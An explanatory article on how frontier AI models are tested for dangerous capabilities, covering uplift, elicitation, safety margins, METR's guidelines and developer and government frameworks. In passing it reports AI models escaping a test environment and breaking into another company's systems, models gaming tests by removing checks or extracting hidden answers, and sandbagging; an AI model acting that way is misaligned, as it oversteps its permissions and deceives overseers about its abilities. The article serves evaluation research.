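# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities: what they could do if misused, and what the next ones will do

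## What frontier red teams ask, and why

A frontier red team tests the most advanced ("frontier") AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm. The term "red team" comes from military exercises and computer security, where one group plays the attacker to find its own side's weak points before a real attacker does. Frontier red teams focus on a few large dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and AI research that a model carries out on its own.

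Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its Frontier Red Team works to find the full extent of what AI systems can do now and tries to "anticipate what comes next". That description covers the field's two main concerns. The first is misuse, or what a person could do with a model that they could not do before. The second is that test results can go out of date quickly, because each test covers one model at one time and developers may release a stronger model a few months later.

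Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they have a model before anyone else does. Governments also have testing teams. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a staff of machine-learning engineers and specialists in hacking, biology and the social sciences. They test models before and after release and share their findings with the developers and with the British and US governments. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, has evaluated Claude in a classified setting. Anthropic's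 *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) explains that government staff did this testing directly because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, and SecureBio, which designed a virology test that Anthropic has used. The usual argument for outside testers is that a developer has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests. Outside testers generally need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release.

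Most other testing of AI models looks for bad output, such as an insult, an invented court case or somebody's private phone number. A single bad answer counts as a failure because the answer itself does the harm, and an ordinary reader can often recognise it. For a frontier red team, the worrying answer may be correct and polite. It can take a specialist to tell whether an answer is correct, and even a correct one seldom gets anybody far towards a weapon or a break-in. A score therefore means little until the testers have decided who would use the model and for what.

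### Questions about misuse

Testers decide what to ask by writing a threat model, which states who might cause a harm, by what route, and which steps an AI model could help with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, illustrates the idea with a gate and a ladder. A harmful outcome lies beyond the gate, and an actor needs the ladder to reach it. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to bring about, not how bad it would be. The rungs are whatever the actor can draw on, such as money, expertise, materials, staff, or a network for distributing the product. A state laboratory starts with most of its rungs in place, while a lone amateur has very few. An AI model can add rungs by writing code, finding the fault in a failed attempt, or drawing up a plan. The remaining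 gap is the actor's distance to harm, and the same model can shorten it a great deal for one actor and hardly at all for another.

Uplift measures how much better people do at a task when a model is added to the resources they already have. Suppose a hundred people who have never done any plumbing try to stop a dripping tap using a search engine and repair videos, and fifty succeed. Another hundred have the same resources and an AI model, and seventy succeed. The uplift is twenty percentage points, regardless of how well the model writes about plumbing. The model would help a professional plumber very little, and it might not help a beginner who lacks a spanner.

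The tap example raises nearly every question a red team has to ask about misuse, starting with which harm a model could help cause and whom it would help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate entries for two kinds of people who might want a chemical or biological weapon. The first covers whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The second covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. That team can already do most of the work, so the threshold is whether a model could replace one of the few hundred top specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop something new. A trial with undergraduates could inform the first judgement but would be nearly useless for the second.

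Testers disagree about what to compare a model with. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for the well-funded team assumes access to the best models of 2023 and nothing later. The AI Security Institute, in its work on crime, compares a model with what people can find on the internet or the dark web. CSIS asks what a model adds to the tools an actor already has, which now include other companies' models. The choice can determine the result. Each release adds only a little to the models just before it, so a tester who compares the two might never raise a concern, even after a long run of small additions. Comparing each release with a world without AI counts all those additions together, but a developer may end up withholding help that anyone can get from a competitor.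 Google defines its threshold against a world without AI, then considers what rival models already offer when it decides whether a release is acceptable.

The reliability of a model's help matters as much as its apparent quality. In a small study that Anthropic described in 2025, novices with a model wrote better plans for a biological-weapons scenario than novices without one, yet even the best model-assisted plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Those models are long out of date, but a team still has to ask whether a better plan would actually work, because a long task can fail at any one of its steps.

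Finally, there are barriers that no text can remove. CSIS finds these lowest in hacking, where the whole operation happens on computers and a model can carry out many of the steps by itself. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and equipment and have hands-on skills that written instructions convey badly. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, since no model can supply enriched uranium or a centrifuge plant. The barrier for propaganda is different, because a model can write any amount of it but cannot supply an audience that trusts the source. CSIS also recommends that testers record whether the same ability helps defenders. In hacking it often does, because people can repair the flaws a model finds.

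Answering all these questions for every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers usually begin with cheap tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common sequence. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, testers look at bottlenecks, the skills that specialists believe hold an attacker back, and check whether the model supplies them. When no clear bottleneck is left, they simulate a long stretch of the threat, for example by having novices work through a safe stand-in for it with and without the model. Each stage costs more than the last but relies on fewer assumptions. Bottleneck tests, in particular, are only useful if specialists have identified the right bottleneck. The ladder picture has the same weakness, because it assumes that someone knows which rungs are missing.

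### Questions about the future

A team that has done all of this and found little uplift still has to ask how much more someone else could get out of the same model. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Google acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than it puts into testing for it, and concludes that its tests should err on the side of caution. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

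Developers cannot repeat every test every week, so they need to add a safety margin to test results for the improvements they expect before the next test. Google builds in this margin by setting "alert thresholds" a little below the capability levels that matter. A model that crosses one may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can move the alert threshold or test more often.

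It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) records that a review in October 2024 found the tests in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company said its techniques could not give such predictions with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. The review also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which means the margin has to cover a longer period.

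A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger protections. It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached one. In February 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold for automating AI research and concluded that the model fell short. But it added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder, and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

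That judgement needs to come early because filters, monitoring and defences against model theft take time to build and test. A warning that arrives with the finished model may be too late. This is why Anthropic said in March 2025 that its models were approaching the threshold for its next set of protections, and put more money and staff into those protections while it still judged the models to be below that threshold.

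### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Discussions of AI safety often conflate three things: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. These three are as distinct as a locksmith's ability to open a stranger's front door, her willingness to do it, and her shop's identity check.

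The distinction matters for interpreting test scores. The AI Security Institute has put a large set of requests for help with crime to a range of models and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies suggests weak refusal training but does not establish that the help would work, and the institute lists "compliance only" among the limits of the exercise. Mistaking refusal for inability is a more dangerous error. A model that declines every question in a biology test gets the same zero as a model that knows no biology. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to check whether a low score comes from refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) before they treat it as a sign of inability.

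Refusals are also an unreliable guide to the worst case, because people find ways around them. Google points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, may be able to remove the safeguards and use the abilities they blocked. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so people can get them without stealing them.

For these reasons, teams test a helpful-only model where they can. This is a version kept for testing that has been trained to help and seldom refuses. Anthropic gave one to some of the participants in its 2025 weapons-planning study. Removing most refusals makes the score a better measure of ability. But the score will overstate what a member of the public could get from the finished product, which is acceptable for estimating the worst case and misleading for anything else. Teams therefore need to test the safeguards separately.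 Google first assesses "inherent" risk, which the model would pose without protections, and then "residual" risk, which remains once they are in place. Helpful-only training doesn't obviously prevent sandbagging, however, since a model that seldom refuses might still deliberately underperform.

Tendency matters most when a model acts without anyone directing each step. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. CSIS observes that a model can be dangerous while obeying its user, as when it helps a criminal, and that a disobedient model isn't necessarily dangerous. In this incident, the models had both the ability and the tendency to break in, and no malicious user was involved. A capability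 test alone would have shown that they could break into such a system, but it would not have indicated that they were going to.

### Where the questions came from

This work largely took its present form in 2023. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI had outside specialists probe it for dangerous abilities, and the same year Anthropic reported on a project with biosecurity experts. In May, Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper distinguished tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's propensity to use them for harm, and argued that developers should use both kinds of result to guide training and release.

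The first developer frameworks followed within months. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, with capability thresholds and matching safety levels modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework in December, whose stated purpose already included forecasting catastrophic risks as well as tracking and evaluating them. Google published its first version in May 2024. Other companies then wrote their own, but their commitments vary. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development plans, and seven include a commitment on elicitation. Without a commitment on elicitation, a developer can satisfy its own policy with tests that make little effort to draw out what a model can do.

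### What the answers decide

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic dropped that structure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The version in force from July 8, 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

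The current policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. None covers hacking. Anthropic does not say in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed a threshold. It puts the results in a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which it argues that the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report. If the argument relies heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must approve it too. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers models that have crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also ask for a review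 at other times. The policy ties consequences to test results less closely than the 2023 promise did, but it requires the company to explain its reasoning, which a simple pass-or-fail test would not.

On paper, Google's link between capability and release is tighter. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", external release requires a safety case, which is a written argument that protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and approval from an internal body. The misuse levels cover weapons, hacking and, tentatively, large-scale manipulation. Reaching one also calls for stronger security around the model's weights. Google still has some discretion. If a model triggers an early alert but Google judges it to be far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

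OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented ones. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond if a model reached Critical.

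In August 2026, after a few days of results from a model called Astra, OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, including training and testing, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. OpenAI acted without having shown that Astra was Critical, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model fell below that level. The company had set out its biology protections in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level, but it was tightening security around Astra after it had already built the model.

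The US government now has its own testing arrangement, but only for hacking. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

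The White House completed the details of its voluntary AI safety tests by August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official would not immediately say what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government is inviting developers to take part and cannot compel them under this scheme. But the government has other powers, and in June it used an export-control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

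CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The objection matters most for models that the agency finds are not covered. That finding depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, which outside specialists cannot check when the benchmark is classified.

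## Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

When an AI model completes a task, its testers learn that it can do the task, but they learn much less when it fails, because the fault may lie in the test. Suppose someone gives a model a household's handwritten shop receipts for a year, asks how much was spent on flour, and gets a wrong answer. The model may be unable to read the handwriting or add up the figures. But the instructions may not have made clear whether bread mix counts as flour. The model may have had no calculator, or it may have used up its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt) before it had read all the receipts. The marking program may have rejected a correct answer because it was in pence instead of pounds. If the cause was one of these problems with the test, a second tester who fixes it could get the correct total from the same model.

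Testers can show that a model has an ability with one genuine success, but to show that it lacks the ability, they would have to rule out success with any realistic amount of effort, and they can try only some of the possible methods. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, compared this problem to judging job candidates in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. An engineer from Anthropic had scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work, but nobody would conclude from this that the engineer could not program.

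Barnes said METR had no systematic way to be confident that it hadn't missed a method that would work very well. She would be more reassured if testers trained a model on examples of a decision the task requires, such as when to abandon an approach and start again, and it still could not decide correctly. But she expected that, with enough examples, most models would do about as well as people, so there was little good evidence of an upper limit on what models could do. Experience with GPT-4 was somewhat reassuring, because the public improved on METR's test results at a pace at the low end of METR's predictions. Those improvements came mainly from OpenAI's further training, and nobody found a single trick that transformed the model. But GPT-4 is only one model, from 2023, and people now give models far more tools and far longer to work.

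Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They also thought that nobody could yet justify many of these assumptions well.

### Ways of drawing out ability

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists five families of elicitation technique. Testers can write prompts that encourage a model to plan or break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model work in a loop and refine what it has done, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier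 AI systems*, an earlier account of the institute's methods, adds further training on the kind of task in question, adjusting the settings that control how varied the model's output is, and getting past safeguards. UK AISI cites research finding that the gains can match those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing power.

Producing several answers helps because a model's output varies by chance from one run to the next. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on any one try, and the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of the next. The chance of failing once is 95%, and the chance of failing twenty times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

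1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each run, a tester who runs it once will almost certainly record a failure, but someone who runs it twenty times will probably see it succeed at least once. Even twenty straight failures would be weak evidence that the model can't solve the puzzle, because they would happen more than a third of the time.

Extra attempts help only if the person can tell which one worked. If the goal of a hacking puzzle is to find a hidden string, the solver knows an attempt worked when the string turns up and can discard the failures. But if only one of someone's twenty plans for growing a rare orchid is sound, finding it may take twenty growing seasons.

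Repeated tries at a task are often not independent. A model that misreads an ambiguous instruction will tend to misread it every time. This may not be visible in an average score. A model that scores 5% on a hundred puzzles may have a 5% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve the same five and never the others. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of twenty tries succeeds, the expected score would rise to about 64% in the first case and stay at 5% in the second. Testers can tell the two cases apart by running each puzzle several times.

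Small improvements on each step of a long task compound. Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If a better prompt or tool raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task about 77% of the time, more than twice as often.

This calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which may be wrong in either direction. One early mistake may spoil every later step, or the model may notice the mistake and correct it. If the model can recognise a failed step and gets one more try with the same 80% chance, it completes each step 96% of the time and all five about 82% of the time. A good scaffold can provide that second try, so a tester who leaves it out may see a model fail two times in three at a task it could usually do.

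### Keeping the experiment honest

Since there are so many things to adjust, the UK AI Security Institute treats elicitation as an experiment and gives its staff a checklist. It asks them to start from a baseline, so that they can tell how much each technique adds, to decide what kind of analysis they are doing, and to run a small pilot study first. They should keep development tasks separate from final test tasks, and check whether the two sets differ in ways that would stop an improvement from carrying over. They should also look for glaring failures and fix them. Finally, they should report the techniques that did not help, which the institute says saves colleagues from repeating the work. A record of failed techniques is also the best evidence an outsider can have that the testers tried hard. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts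 of its advice as norms that are still developing.

In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, recommended dividing a test's questions into three sets (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run. With 200 questions, that could mean four for exploring, 150 for tuning and 46 for the reported score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. But the network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to log every change, with the reason for it and its effect.

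A model may fail a test because of how it is run rather than how the evaluators prompt it. Different companies may run versions of the same model that differ materially in ability, for example because one company has compressed it to save money. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to compare a few early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large difference.

### METR's guidelines

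In March 2024, METR published the fullest public account of how to treat failed tests. Its guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without doing all of that work themselves. METR gives three reasons for not just testing a model as it stands. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model could train it further. Even without further training, the many users of a popular model will try many approaches. And a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Evaluators make that kind of cheating harder when they actively try to draw out the model's abilities.

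Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. They give it the best scaffold they have, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, they count the result from the best-performing one. If a new model uses its tools worse than its predecessor did, that suggests the evaluators need to do more elicitation.

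They then read through the remaining failures on the development tasks and sort them into three kinds. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, a refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea or cannot use something it read earlier. A trade-off has an easy fix in one setting, but the fix could cause trouble in another. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would solve that problem but might make it fail a task that needs care.

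METR suggests ways to judge whether a borderline failure is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The same mistake should also recur and lean the same way. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could fix that, but if it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, it probably has a real weakness in judgement. Not knowing today's date is also a spurious failure, because one line in every prompt would supply it, but lacking a hint that helps with only one task is a real failure.

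How evaluators handle a failure depends on whether it is spurious, real or a trade-off. They remove every spurious failure, even in the final test, by fixing the fault and running the task again, patching it by hand and letting the model continue, or counting the attempt as a success. They make a good-faith effort to overcome real failures on the development tasks, through further training or a better scaffold, but count any that appear in the final test against the model. They can either fix trade-offs in the final test, as they would spurious failures, or work on them during development and then count any that remain as real. They may stop development once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. An outsider can later read the records of the final test and check whether each failure was rightly counted against the model.

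Several patterns in the scores are warning signs. Success should be close to certain on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. A model that does badly on easy tasks has probably had poor elicitation, and one that sometimes succeeds at very hard tasks may be guessing. Scores such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on one task suggest that the instructions can be read in two ways or that something keeps crashing. If the model scores much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the test, because removing spurious failures is meant to reveal hidden ability.

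Evaluators can also test the procedure itself. METR suggests applying it to a well-understood model to see whether the score is reasonable. A harder check uses a "password-locked" model, trained to perform below its ability unless the prompt contains a password. A sound procedure should get the same score with or without the password, though METR did not require this check. A model might also do worse when it recognises a test, and METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their capabilities.

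At the end, the evaluators write a report explaining every failure in the final test. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, somebody checks both claims afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing later performance with the projection. For the first claim, evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain within a week. METR accepts that a team trying a hundred strategies might still find one that does, so an honest declaration can turn out to be wrong a month later.

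METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method, and that it had no experimental confirmation that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework, and expanded its set of tasks. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Most of the new estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones. This is modest evidence that the earlier results did not depend on one set of tools, although METR left out 19 older models, some because they would have needed a substantially different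 scaffold. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and warned that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

METR also no longer relies on testing one model at a time. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set the aim of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, and its assessments now draw on information from inside companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had more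 than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders cannot read the redacted evidence and dispute how METR interpreted it, as a third party could with the records of failures under the 2024 guidelines.

### The safety margin

Users keep finding better prompts and tools, often soon after a release, so even a carefully elicited score needs a safety margin. Suppose a developer has committed to stronger protections once a model can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and its newest model completes 38%. If the testers expect better prompts and tools to add ten percentage points over the next six months, and allow five more for error, the adjusted score is 53%, so the developer should put the protections in place now.

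The estimate of ten points is the weak point. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers may be able to infer it from earlier assessments when a new model is only a small step up from the last. After a bigger jump, past gains are a poor guide, so they may have to run new experiments. With or without adding a margin, developers can also give a result an expiry date and test again after that date. This is safer when nobody knows how fast techniques will improve, but it means paying for the tests again.

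Evaluators have to remove spurious failures before they add a margin to a score, because a margin cannot correct a score that was wrong to begin with. If a bug cuts the instructions in half and the model scores zero, adding fifteen points gives fifteen, whatever the model can really do.

### How hard to try

Testers could keep trying new elicitation methods indefinitely, so they need a way to decide when to stop. They usually match their effort to what the people they are worried about could do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking how much those people would realistically invest, which techniques they could use, and what alternatives they have. UK AISI distinguishes three resources: the technical skill to apply elicitation methods, the subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the computing power for expensive set-ups such as teams of models. A lone beginner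 may have none of these, while a government laboratory has all three and could also train the model further if it had a copy.

More effort does not always make a better test. If the concern is misuse by a beginner, an expert's prompts will overstate the danger, because a beginner would not know what to ask. UK AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. For motivated and well-funded attackers, it plans more specialised elicitation, but it said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what such people could achieve.

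Matching a test to an attacker's assumed skill has its own weakness, because that skill can change. Once an expert publishes a good scaffold, a beginner can download it and do more than a threat model from last spring assumed. People can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for details, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but testers usually examine a single model on its own.

Time and money also limit how thoroughly models are tested. In 2024, UK AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days, a standard round with some manual elicitation took one to two weeks, and a full investigation with specialists could take several weeks. Worrying or surprising results at one tier prompted testing at the next. The institute acknowledged that its automated tests had low accuracy and gave low confidence that they had found a model's best performance. A false negative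 at that stage does the most damage because nothing then prompts testers to look harder. The institute regarded the reliability of the quicker tiers as an open question.

Few developers explain publicly how they decide whether their elicitation is thorough enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One criterion was whether a company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match the attackers it has in mind. OpenAI scored 90%, for setting out several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%. Both acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and named some methods, but gave no figures. Five companies scored zero. Scores were lower on whether a policy accounts for later improvements through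 further training or better scaffolds. The highest was 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

These scores measure what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might test thoroughly and publish little, or make a detailed commitment and ignore it, and that they checked whether a process existed, not how good it was. They also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced. A company that scored zero may therefore still test well, but when it reports that its model failed a dangerous task, its policy doesn't help outsiders judge how strongly that failure suggests the model is safe.

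### When a test overstates ability

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Its training data may have included the questions and answers. If evaluators tune their prompts on the final tasks, scores will rise on those tasks but perhaps not on others. The grading may be too lenient, or the answer may be available somewhere in the test environment. A success is strong evidence of capability only once testers have ruled out these problems.

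The METR guidelines deliberately make it harder to discount a success than to excuse a failure. Evaluators may not conclude that a model has memorised a task just because it did unusually well. They need specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotation from a known solution, or a high score alongside reasoning that shows little understanding. They may change and rerun a task they suspect is faulty only if it has a clear bug or if people who repeat it find it much easier than before. METR worries that a developer could otherwise make a dangerous model look safe by declaring its successes spurious. Under this rule, some inflated scores will stand. That is usually the better error in a safety test, but a developer that acts on an inflated score may needlessly withhold useful help from biologists or security engineers.

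Models now produce some of these false successes themselves. NAAIMES lists several ways they score without solving the task, including looking up answers online, removing checks that their work fails, and finding leftover solution files. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and using other models to search the records for cheating.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's unedited written reasoning. Outside evaluators have often had less access, although OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. The result still depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it found more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source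 code that described the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may also be wrong, since the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. METR also thinks the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so the testers' own choices may cause some of the cheating.

Lenient marking is harder to notice, because nothing in the record looks wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, models fix faults in real software and a program marks each fix by running a set of checks. In March 2026, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by recent models that had passed those checks. Anyone who read the benchmark score as a measure of usable work would have overestimated the models considerably. METR cautioned, however,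 that the agents had worked without further elicitation or human feedback, either of which might have made some of the rejected fixes acceptable.

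## Specialists' probing and question tests

Nobody can safely check a model's advice about biological weapons by following it, so developers ask specialists to read and judge what the model writes. In open-ended probing, specialists question a model freely for hours and follow up on anything that looks worrying. This can uncover a danger that nobody had thought to look for, but the result depends on who is asking, and nobody can repeat the probing exactly. Specialists also write fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, which testers can put to every new model. Testers can then compare scores between models, but the questions cover only what the specialists thought to ask.

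### Anthropic's 2023 biology project

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) is an early public account of such probing. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts assessing whether its model could give harmful biological information. It used biology to try out a method it hoped to repeat in other fields.

The experts and Anthropic first worked out a threat model that specified which kinds of information are dangerous, how someone would combine them, and how accurate and frequent the model's help would have to be to pose a threat. The experts then used a secure interface built for the project, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public service. They also learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get past its refusals.

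The project needed both knowledge of biology and practice with models. A virologist can tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake and knows which steps people usually get wrong. But a virologist who is new to AI may assume that a vague reply is the best the model can do, when a more specific question would have produced the missing detail. Somebody who works with models every day knows how to rephrase the question, but may be impressed by a confident answer that would fail in a laboratory. Anthropic estimated that the two kinds of specialist would together need at least 100 hours with a model to understand its true abilities in one field.

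The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas they studied, but more often in others. There were signs that larger models were more capable, and Anthropic thought that access to tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone trying to misuse biology to work faster than they could with only the internet, and to do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects to be small but growing fast, and thought the danger could become real within two or three years.

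The project also led to safeguards. Changes in training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and filters made it harder to collect the long series of expert answers needed to build a weapon. Anthropic had added both to its public model by the time it published the work.

Anthropic withheld the details of its findings as too sensitive and briefed governments and other developers instead. It also built numerical tests during the project but published no scores, so readers have its conclusions but not the evidence. The comparison with the internet rested on judgement too, because the project had not measured how much faster people work with a model than with a search engine. Anthropic called measuring this a very important experiment to run repeatedly, and researchers have since run such trials with groups of participants.

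### When experts disagree

By March 2025, some outside experts told Anthropic that its model knew more about certain aspects of making a weapon, while others found so many critical failures in its plans that they did not think an attack based on them could succeed. They could both be right, since a model can know more and still make a mistake in each plan that would cause it to fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice through the key practical steps. It did not publish what each expert had examined, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about the same answers or looked at different ones.

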